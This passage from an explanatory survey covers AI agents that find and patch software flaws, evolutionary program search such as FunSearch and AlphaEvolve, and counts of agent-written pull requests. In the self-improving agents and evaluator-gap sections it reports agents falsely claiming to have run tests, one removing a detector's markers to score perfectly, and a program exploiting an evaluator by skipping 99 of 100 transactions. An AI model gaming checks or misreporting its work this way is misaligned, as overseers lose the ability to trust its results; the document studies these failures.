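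The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C and 12 in Java. These are better evidence of practical value, since the organisers couldn't have made them too easy by accident. The teams supplied patches for 11 of them, all in Java. The average patch took 45 minutes.

DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task, where a task is any single success, such as a proof, a patch, a verdict on a static analyser's warning, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total and found 72 different flaws, planted or not, which works out to about $5,000 per flaw. This is within the range of ordinary bug bounties, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cost per flaw would be lower for a single user, because several teams paid separately to find the same flaws.

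In Feng and colleagues' terms, the people in this contest were observers. The scope was also larger than that of GenProg's self-repairing web server, which had relied on an attack to locate the flaw. A contest can leave out a project's maintainers, who in practice decide whether to accept a patch, but DARPA included them afterwards. It offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for work on important real software and tracked how they dealt with the projects. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 more flaws.

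### Agents from Google and OpenAI

Companies built similar agents for their own use and for open-source projects. Google's Big Sleep reads code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. In November 2024 Google reported that Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in the database program SQLite. The developers had fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. By August 2025 Google had announced 20 more flaws. The agent found and reproduced each one on its own, but an expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

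Google's CodeMender, presented in October 2025, patches security flaws and rewrites existing code to rule out whole classes of them. Google said that the affected projects had received 72 of its fixes in six months, and that researchers had reviewed every patch before it was sent. A developer's acceptance of a fix provides some outside confirmation, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

OpenAI's Aardvark, also from October 2025, monitors a repository for new commits. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated environment, then proposes a patch for a person to review. OpenAI later renamed it Codex Security. Clubic's *GitHub veut éliminer les failles avant chaque mise en prod* reports OpenAI's own figures from a trial in which the tool examined 1.2 million commits and identified 792 critical flaws and 10,561 of high severity, or nearly one for every 100 commits.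 The projects included Chromium and PHP. The totals don't show how many of the flaws the developers have confirmed.

### Mythos Preview and what outsiders have confirmed

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, when about 150 more joined. Outsiders cannot check that number because most of the code and findings are private.

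Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects, and the evidence there is better. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports 23,019 possible flaws, of which Anthropic estimated 6,202 to be high or critical. An article on longform.social describes what happened to those 6,202:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated to be high or critical | 6,202 |
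| Assessed by six independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Judged to be real flaws | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Judged to be real and also high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |

A rate of nine real flaws in ten alarms is far higher than VulDeePecker's one in nine on real code. If the assessed findings are typical, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings are real and serious. The rest, more than a third, would be false or less serious than estimated, so somebody still has to check each finding.

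In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none had been patched, and he objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Much of the secrecy follows from a standard convention. As Anthropic explains, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. Outsiders therefore had to take most of the results on trust for months.

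### Reports waiting for a patch

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had sent 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and that 97 of those findings (6%) had a confirmed patch. The alliance also says that less than 1% of all the flaws found had been patched, but this figure compares patches in open-source projects with the 10,000 flaws that the partners found in their own software.

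Most of these reports were no more than a few weeks old, so the 6% is less worrying than it would be after a year. The maintainers may also have dealt with the worst flaws first. According to the website AI Update, 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported (14%) had been patched. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, according to the same site, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

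Checking a report takes time even for specialists. Help Net Security reports that when the security company Forescout studied networking software, automated analysis produced 312 possible flaws in about 10 hours. Researchers then spent about 80 hours testing and reviewing them, and confirmed 99. A company can pay for that work, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers who have to check every outside report themselves.

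The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, had this problem before Mythos Preview existed. A language model can take a minute to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, while a maintainer may need hours to be sure the report is wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said more than 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. The project had paid bounties since 2019, and stopped at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit unchecked reports.

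Stenberg did not object to AI as such. A few months earlier he had praised a researcher whose AI-assisted search for bugs in curl led to dozens of fixes. The maintainers needed somebody to check the output before it reached them, as Google's experts did with Big Sleep's reports.

### GitHub's automatic fixes

If agents can find flaws faster than people can repair them, agents could write the repairs too. GitHub's earlier tool, Copilot Autofix, suggested a fix for each scanner alert. It dealt with more than 460,000 alerts in 2025, according to Clubic, and the average time to resolve an alert fell from 1.29 hours to 0.66.

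Agentic Autofix, which GitHub introduced in October 2026, also checks its own work. Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub vice president, describes the process in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (2026). After writing a fix, the agent reruns the scanner to check that the alert has gone and runs the project's tests to check that nothing else has broken. The customer then decides whether to merge the fix, a role Feng and colleagues call "approver".

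Much of the checking depends on the quality of the scanner. One of GitHub's scanners, CodeQL, builds a model of the code and searches it for known patterns. Another uses AI to look for faults in a program's logic and covers additional languages (Help Net Security, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, 2026). A fix that removes the pattern will clear the alert even if the danger remains. Getafix faced the same risk earlier with Infer's warnings.

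Oliveira says that customers using the earlier Autofix cleared their backlog of alerts four times as fast as people without it. This is a company figure, and closing an alert doesn't necessarily make a program safer. He would rather measure whether a codebase contains fewer serious flaws over time and whether fewer new ones reach users. He also advises teams to remove duplicates and false alarms first, then start with flaws that attackers can reach in systems that matter, rather than turn thousands of old alerts into thousands of pull requests.

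When asked who is responsible if a patch closes one flaw and opens another, Oliveira said that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests and that customers decide what to merge. SC Media's *Wiz agent finds Snowflake repo flaw in code co-authored by GitHub Copilot Autofix* describes a case from June 2026 in which a change to a public repository of the data company Snowflake, written partly by the earlier Autofix, replaced a safe way of handling text from strangers with an unsafe one. The flaw exposed a password-like token for an internal system.

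An agent from the security company Wiz found the flaw five days later, and Snowflake repaired it the same day by restoring the old code. Snowflake said nobody except Wiz had used the token. Wiz's researchers pointed out that AI assistants often lack information about why a programmer chose a particular pattern. The project's version history might have contained the reason if whoever wrote the safe version had recorded it.

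## Evolutionary agents that write and improve programs, 2023 to 2026

An agent that fixes a bug can stop once the tests pass. Some tasks, such as packing parcels into fewer boxes or improving on the best known solution to a mathematical problem, have no such stopping point. For these, an evolutionary coding agent keeps varying programs until the budget runs out, using an evaluator to select which ones to keep.

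### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and tried it on the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid whose edges wrap around, with no three in a line. In two dimensions, the grid is three by three and the maximum is four points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points and the maximum is unknown, but a computer can easily check any proposed set.

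The researchers wrote most of the program. This fixed part, the skeleton, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch could change only the function that assigns the priorities. It gave a language model two earlier versions of the function, with the better one last, and prompted it to write the next. The model did the job that random mutation and crossover did in GenProg.

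FunSearch divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, so that they don't all become near-copies of one idea. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

FunSearch used about a million samples from the model to find a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. People contributed more to a related result on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. FunSearch first raised the known lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the winning program and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The upper bound is 2.756, so the exact growth rate is still unknown.

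FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On 100,000 simulated items, the usual rule exceeded the theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and FunSearch's rule exceeded that minimum by 0.03%.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected the method to work best on problems with a fast evaluator, a score that shows partial progress, and a small part that can be evolved separately. Most bug reports, like the one about the shop's account page, don't come with a score that shows partial progress.

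### One round of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can change hundreds of lines across a program in any language, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

1. *Marked code.* The user supplies a working program and puts special comments around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest stays fixed.
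2. *Prompt.* AlphaEvolve picks a parent program and some other earlier programs from its database. It sends them to the model with their scores, the instructions, and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. *Edit.* The model replies with pairs of code blocks, one to find in the parent and one to replace it with. In 2025 the fast model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many of these edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
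4. *Staged evaluation.* The evaluator runs the new program on small, easy tests first, and only promising programs go on to harder ones. This matters because a full evaluation can take 100 hours of computing. A separate model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.
5. *Database.* AlphaEvolve stores the program with its scores. The database combines islands with a method based on MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so an unusual program can survive even if its score isn't the highest.

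In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```text
database = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose from database
    edit = model(instructions, examples, parent, scores)
    child = apply edit to parent
    run child on the tests, easiest first
    if child does well enough at every stage:
        add child and its score to database
return the best program in database
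```

### Three generations of a packing rule

Suppose the shop packs parcels into boxes that hold 10 kg each. Parcels arrive one at a time, and nobody may move a parcel after packing it. The fixed code puts each parcel in the open box with the highest priority, choosing the oldest box in a tie, and opens a new box if the parcel fits nowhere. The marked code starts like this:

```python
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
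def priority(parcel, room):
    return 0
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

The evaluator replays two days. On Monday the parcels weigh 5, 7, 3 and 5 kg, and on Tuesday 6, 5, 2, 4 and 3 kg. The score is the negative of the total number of boxes, so higher is better.

| Generation | Rule | Monday | Tuesday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Oldest box with room | 3 boxes | 3 boxes | −6 |
| 1 | Fullest box with room: `return -room` | 2 boxes | 3 boxes | −5 |
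| 2 | Emptiest box: `return room` | 3 boxes | 2 boxes | −5 |
| 3 | A box the parcel would nearly fill, otherwise the emptiest | 2 boxes | 2 boxes | −4 |

The first edit helps on Monday, because the 3 kg parcel now goes on top of the 7 kg one and leaves room for the last 5 kg. On Tuesday the same rule puts the 2 kg parcel with the 6 kg one, which leaves a 2 kg gap that no later parcel fits.

The second edit solves Tuesday and spoils Monday. Its total is no better than the first edit's, so a search that kept only one best program would probably discard it. A database that values variety keeps both, and the next prompt can show the model two programs that succeed on different days. The model then combines them:

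```python
def priority(parcel, room):
    if room - parcel <= 1:
        return 100
    return room
```

The parcels weigh 40 kg in total, so any rule needs at least four boxes. Several of FunSearch's packing rules worked similarly, using the fullest bin only when the fit was tight.

### What outsiders can check about AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on over 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems where AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to state them for it.

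The best-known result is a method for multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, with four rows and four columns each. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Special methods that need fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work when applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed method to whole or half values before checking it, so a method that was only approximately right couldn't pass.

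| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 48 multiplications for complex 4 × 4 matrices | Google published the method, and anyone can multiply it out |
| 593 spheres around a central one | Google published the arrangement, and anyone can measure the distances |
| 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered by a scheduling rule | Google published the rule, but the workloads and the saving are private |
| Gemini training time cut by 1% through 23% faster matrix code | Google's own measurements |
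| Attention, a core operation of language models, sped up by 32% in one setup | Google's own measurements |

The scheduling rule resembles the parcel rule. It ranks the machines that could run a waiting job by how much of each machine's free processor time and memory the job would use. Other software has already excluded machines that can't run the job, so a poor ranking can waste capacity but can't assign the job to an unsuitable machine. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't used, then measured the 0.7% after introducing the rule across its data centres. This procedure is sensible, but nobody outside Google can repeat it.

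Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service (Google Cloud, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*). Researchers can also use open versions such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A coding agent's scaffold is also a program, so researchers can try to improve it with the same kind of search. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Real agents cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test.

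The system starts with one coding agent. In each round it selects parent agents from an archive, and each parent edits a copy of its own code, for example to add a tool. The system then tests the new agents on coding tasks and adds only those that still work to the archive. The archive lets a later agent descend from one that wasn't the best at the time. The language model and the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive don't change.

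The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench tasks and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot, a benchmark with exercises in several programming languages. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests, so the developers had the system try to reduce such claims and scored it with a detector. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

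Later systems changed other parts of the procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

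### The dispute over what evolution adds

By 2026 many systems had added new rules for choosing parent programs, keeping variety and dividing work among models. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether this complexity helps. One of their two simple methods asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of their scores, and requests another batch.

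Each simple method and ShinkaEvolve had a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The table shows four of these problems. AlphaEvolve's results come from its paper, and its runs probably had a much larger budget.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
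| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The successive batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and the independent programs did so on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual results. The successive batches also use earlier programs, as evolution does, so the comparison mainly tests selection by score.

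How people stated a problem affected the results more than how the computer searched. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and every method in the comparison had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result on packing circles in all three runs with its usual expert advice, but in only one of three with minimal advice.

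They also used the methods to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. All the automatic designs did worse than asking for several answers and choosing the most common one. Scores varied so much between runs that the searches tended to pick scaffolds that had scored well by luck. The same could happen to any system that evolves its own scaffold and tests each version only a few times.

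Comparisons between evolutionary systems are unreliable when they rest on few runs, and most papers report only one to three. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 rounds each. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places cheaply, EvoX had the lowest expected score from a single run but the highest from the best of 40. On another task, AdaEvolve gained nothing after round 40, so the money for later rounds would have been better spent on new runs.

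*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a much-simplified system that used Claude Fable 5.1 and a home computer to beat ten records on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings. The run cost $27.72, and Packomania accepted the results. According to Sander's log, the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the model made its first edit, and it accounts for about three-quarters of the total improvement over the old records. After the first $5, another $23 added only 0.02 to a total of nearly 60. The run therefore shows that those records were easy to beat and is weak evidence for evolution, although it seemed to show that one person could match the large laboratories.

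The evidence for evolution is strongest on hard problems. Novikov and colleagues compared the full AlphaEvolve with a version that always gave the model the same starting program, and the full version did clearly better at both matrix multiplication and touching spheres. The sphere problem also has the largest gap in the table above, perhaps because a good solution takes many successive improvements, though AlphaEvolve's larger budget could explain much of it.

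*FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system's design can affect its results even when cost is equal. Its system uses an expensive model to propose strategies and a cheap one to write and improve the code. With $1 per run, it averaged 0.784 on a signal-filtering task, while four other evolutionary systems scored between 0.662 and 0.676. The comparison included neither of Gideoni's simple methods, so it shows that some evolutionary systems waste money but doesn't show that evolution beats simple sampling.

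There is reasonable evidence that learning from earlier programs helps on hard problems, but little evidence that the elaborate selection rules help. Circle packing is now nearly useless for settling the question because many systems' results match to four decimal places.

### Agents that run the search

In AlphaEvolve, the model proposes changes but does not choose which earlier programs it sees. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) argue that this becomes harder to justify as models improve, because no search strategy is best for every problem, and if people fix the strategy in advance, a better model can improve only the candidate programs. They cite a comparison of 30 fixed strategies in which none reliably beat a simple baseline and the full OpenEvolve method came last.

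AgentDiscover lets a coding agent run the search. The agent looks up earlier attempts in a database, runs its own experiments, and decides when to submit a candidate. A server scores the candidate outside the agent's working environment and replies with a message about the agent's progress. The database records which ideas each candidate used and which program it came from, so the agent can imitate a classical search method with a single query. For example, it can request the best candidate for each idea, as in MAP-Elites.

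An agent that works for hours accumulates a long record, which makes each step more expensive and can make the agent stick to its early ideas. When an agent in AgentDiscover gets stuck, it saves what it has learned and stops, and a new agent continues with the same database but without the old conversation. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that AgentDiscover matched or beat every system using the same model on eleven standard tasks, and that its programs would have won seven past contests on the programming site AtCoder. These are the developers' own results, and a winning score is easier to beat once the contest is over and the other contestants can't respond.

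*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the islands and the archive but puts a persistent agent on each island. Between official evaluations, the agent can write and run up to ten small experiments for each candidate it submits. In a packing task, it can generate its own sequences of parcels to check where a rule leaves gaps, but it has no access to the sequences used for scoring.

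The researchers compared this with an otherwise identical system whose agents couldn't run experiments. The agents with experiments wrote better programs for packing and factory scheduling, with each of three models. They also needed far fewer official evaluations than the alternatives to reach the same quality, at a comparable cost. This is good evidence that the experiments helped, but not that agents should choose the whole search strategy, since AgenticEvolve still fixes much of it.

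### Which powers the agent should hold

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, divide the search into three powers: using past results to direct it (*govern*), writing the next candidate (*propose*), and deciding whether that candidate is valid and how well it scores (*judge*). They argue that an agent should have wide freedom to propose but not govern or judge. Their system, EvoTrias, gives the agent one task at a time. Ordinary software chooses the parent program, the examples and the notes from earlier attempts. It also prevents the agent from reading the evaluator's code or the results of other tasks.

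An experiment on OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software, supports letting a coding agent choose what to change. The software has about 680,000 lines of code, far more than a model can read in one request, but an agent can explore the repository. The researchers had an agent improve one part of the software and measured the results on 300 optimisation problems. After 50 rounds, EvoTrias had improved the software by 13.2%, while the same agent working alone had improved it by 4.6%.

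To test whether the agent should control the search, the EvoTrias paper compared its system with a version in which the agent chose its own parents and lessons and had access to the full history. Both versions used the same model, evaluator and number of candidates.

| Who directs the search | Circle packing | Signal filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software | 2.6340 | 0.760 |
| The agent | 2.6253 | 0.639 |

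The agent's version also used 19 to 28% more tokens per run because it kept rereading a growing history. This is a fair test of that version, although it covers only two tasks with three runs each. It is weaker evidence against AgentDiscover, which the study didn't include and which starts new agents and queries a database to avoid such rereading.

In both EvoTrias and CORAL, agents direct their own search. Across seven mathematical tasks, a run of EvoTrias cost $41 on average, compared with $115 for CORAL with four agents. Systems that use single model calls cost less than either.

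To test the effect of giving agents the power to judge programs, Ai and colleagues let them read the evaluator's code for the signal-filtering task, including its fixed test signals. The researchers then scored the finished programs on the benchmark's signals and on new kinds of signal.

| System | Evaluator's code | Benchmark score | Score on new kinds of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Visible | 0.793 | 0.705 |
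| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Visible | 0.789 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Visible | 0.803 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.741 |

When the systems could see the code, every benchmark score rose, by 0.093 on average, but scores on new kinds of signal rose by an average of only 0.009. Two of the three systems did worse on new signals than when the code was hidden. Their programs had overfitted to the visible signals, much as GenProg's patches overfitted to their tests. The single CORAL agent improved on new signals, probably because the code also describes the task. A team could describe the task fully and still hide the test cases.

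### Gaps in the evaluator

Hiding an evaluator doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In the parcel example, code that the search can't change puts every parcel in a box. If the search could change that code too, and the evaluator counted boxes without checking for missing parcels, the winning program would pack nothing and get the best possible score, 0.

Oved and colleagues found a similar fault in a benchmark that other researchers had already used. The task was to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as soon as possible. The evaluator checked that the schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it listed all 100. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction, skipped the other 99, and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one of the three workloads, which is harder to notice because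 the score looks believable.

FrugalEvo's record circle packing enlarges the circles slightly, within the rounding error that its evaluator allows. Sander allowed no error and used a separate program to check each packing. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found and corrected flaws that allowed reward hacking in several published evaluators.

In its most important uses of AlphaEvolve, Google had safeguards beyond the evaluator. AlphaEvolve tested its faster attention code on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Few users have experts who can do that, so most must rely on the evaluator to catch nearly every error.

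Writing the evaluator is therefore a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. In Feng and colleagues' terms, a person is only an observer once such a search is running, so a mistake in the evaluator can affect thousands of candidates before anyone looks at one.

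More searching also makes it more likely that some candidate will exploit a gap. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs (5%) found the trick of scheduling a single transaction, so a single run would probably have missed it.

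## How much software agents now write, and with what effect, 2025 and 2026

Agents mostly do ordinary programming, and record packings and scheduling rules are a tiny part of the code they write. Much of the ordinary work passes through GitHub, where the company and outsiders can try to count it. *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on activity on its site, appeared on 28 October and covers the twelve months to the end of September.

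In March 2026 agents started 17% of all pull requests, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's summary of the report. By September they started more than 40%, or 110 million that month. About 87% of these changed more than one file, compared with 79% of pull requests in which GitHub detected no agent.

GitHub counts a pull request as an agent's if an agent it can detect wrote the first draft, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). A person may have rewritten half of that draft before merging it, so the 40% is not a share of lines of code. GitHub calls its count of agents a minimum. The totals leave out spam and known bots and generally include private repositories, according to *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026).

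The same figures imply that other pull requests increased too. If agents opened about 18 million in March and that was 17% of the total, people and undetected agents opened around 90 million. The same calculation for September gives up to 165 million. GitHub gained users during this time, but it seems unlikely that people working by hand nearly doubled their output in six months. Agents that GitHub didn't detect probably account for a good part of the increase.

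Activity rose most steeply from about June. GitHub links this to better models, agents that can keep track of a job for several days, and the option of running agents on GitHub's or other companies' computers instead of one's own. It doesn't say how much each contributed. Use of Copilot's cloud agent, which works unattended, grew by 230% in a year, compared with 85% for its agent chat, where the developer stays in the conversation.

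### Other counts of the same thing

Counts of agents' pull requests can differ widely. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu*, citing the news site The Information, gives about 4 million for September 2025 and over 17 million for March 2026, which fits the Octoverse figures. But according to ETN's *Microsoftin data*, a report by Microsoft, which owns GitHub, shows an increase from 83,000 to only 2.3 million in ten months.

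Microsoft's report evidently covers a small part of GitHub. It counts 380 million pushes (uploads of commits) in the first quarter of 2026. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* reports 3.35 billion for September 2026 alone, 4.9 times as many as a year earlier. September 2025 must therefore have had nearly 700 million, already more than Microsoft's count for a whole quarter of 2026. Perhaps Microsoft counted only public repositories.

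Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an independent tracker, covers only public repositories. It found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September 2026. That is lower than GitHub's figure but of the same order. The similarity is some reassurance, because GitHub sells a coding agent and has an interest in showing that people use such agents.

### How researchers detect an agent

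Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, counted projects instead of pull requests. They looked for traces of 63 coding agents in 128,018 public projects on GitHub. An agent can leave four kinds of trace:

- *Files.* Many projects contain a file of instructions for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. Others list such a file in `.gitignore`, which tells Git not to store it, and so reveal that somebody has one.
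- *Authors.* A commit may name the agent as its author, or as a co-author in a line at the end of the message.
- *Branches.* Some agents name their branches in a fixed way, for example starting with `copilot/`.
- *Labels.* A pull request may have a label such as `codex`.

The researchers found traces of agents in the files of 15,467 projects. Another 12,951 projects had no traces in their files but included commits that an agent helped write. Together, these projects make up 22.2% of the sample, which is the lower estimate for 21 February 2026.

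The upper estimate tries to include projects that leave no visible trace. Among projects with agent files, only 61% also had detectable agent commits. Robbes and colleagues assume that commits reveal the same share of agent users among projects without such files. The estimated number of adopters is then

$$15{,}467 + \frac{12{,}951}{0.6103} \approx 36{,}687$$

or 28.7% of the sample. They call this a very rough approximation, and it could be wrong in either direction. Some projects may have added an agent file and never used the agent, in which case the 61% is too low as a rate of detection, and the estimate too high. On the other hand, a developer who keeps agent files out of a project may also be more likely to keep the agent's name out of the commits. By the end of May, the two estimates had risen to 31.6% and 38.2%.

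False alarms are rare. The researchers checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests that their method had flagged, and found nine clear errors and 34 borderline cases in total. Missed agents are a much bigger problem. Claude Code has a setting that removes its name from commits, and Codex lets users change how it names branches. If the shop's programmer asks an agent in his terminal to fix `average`, reads the two new lines and commits them himself, the commit may look exactly like his own work. Amplifying has the same difficulty with agents that run only in a terminal, because the user opens the pull request. It warns that an agent's absence from its table doesn't mean that few people use that agent.

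"Adoption" can also mean very little use. Of the projects with visible agent files, 35% had no detectable agent commits, while in 19% agents had helped with more than a fifth of all commits since adoption. Agent files appeared in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest tenth. They were also common (25%) in the tenth with the most pull requests, so agents aren't confined to small new programs.

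The sample probably understates how much agents do on GitHub as a whole. Each project needed at least 10 stars (bookmarks from users who like it), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. Robbes and colleagues also fixed the list in August 2025, so it excludes projects created later. According to @IT, new repositories produced about 55% of all commits from June 2026 on.

### Why merge rates disagree

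GitHub reports that people merged 83% of agents' pull requests within two weeks in February 2026 and 90% in September. For pull requests with no detected agent, the rate was about 86% in both months.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* introduced AIDev, a large collection of pull requests by five coding agents. Academic studies of this data found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Other data from 2025 also give lower acceptance rates than GitHub's latest figure.

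| Agents' pull requests | Period | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with at least 100 stars | May to July 2025 | 80 to 81% |
| GitHub's Copilot agent only | August to November 2025 | About 69% |
| All of GitHub, within two weeks | February 2026 | 83% |
| All of GitHub, within two weeks | September 2026 | 90% |

The first row comes from a study of 25,264 pull requests, described in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). The second row is derived from Sohail and colleagues' figures for Copilot's 7,581 pull requests.

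The most obvious explanation is that by September 2026 the models were much better than those of mid-2025, and developers had learned which tasks to give them. GitHub's own figures rose by seven points in seven months.

The choice of repositories probably matters as much. Agents' pull requests, unlike people's, are mostly in repositories with few or no stars, where the person who requested a change often merges it. In a well-known project, a maintainer who never asked for the change has to be persuaded. If a larger share of agents' pull requests goes to people's own projects, the overall merge rate can rise even if the code gets no better. Suppose, using invented figures, that people merge 95% of agents' pull requests in their own projects and 70% in shared ones. If the share in their own projects grows from 50% to 80%, the overall rate rises from 82.5% to 90%, about the same increase that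 GitHub reported. Some shift of this kind is plausible, because more than half of recent commits were in new repositories.

Merge rates also depend on what is counted. A cloud agent may open a pull request for every attempt, so if only its third attempt is merged, its merge rate is 33%. A developer who tries three versions in a terminal and opens a pull request only for the last has a merge rate of 100% with the same agent and the same code. Counting only pull requests merged within two weeks also treats a slow but successful review as a failure, while counting all eventual merges does not.

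None of these rates is good evidence that agents now write better changes than people. GitHub's comparison also counts undetected agents among "the others" and doesn't match tasks by difficulty.

### After the merge

A merge rate doesn't measure what happens to the code after it is merged. The study of 25,264 pull requests, for example, didn't cover later bug fixes or reverts, in which a project undoes a change.

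Counting fixes after a merge is not enough to compare the reliability of agents' and people's code, because the changes compared must also be similar in size and kind. Robbes and colleagues found that commits written with an agent's help were larger than those by people alone. Śliwerski and colleagues had found in 2005 that changes that led to later fixes were almost three times as large as the rest. Agent-assisted commits would therefore probably need more follow-up fixes per commit even if an agent's lines were exactly as reliable as a person's.

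A study by He and others, summarised by Robbes and colleagues, compared projects before and after they adopted the programming tool Cursor with projects that didn't adopt it, so that changes affecting all of them would cancel out. Development sped up in the first two months after adoption, but static analysis warnings and code complexity increased over time. If that pattern is general, some of the time saved at first is later spent on maintenance, though the study covers an early version of one tool.

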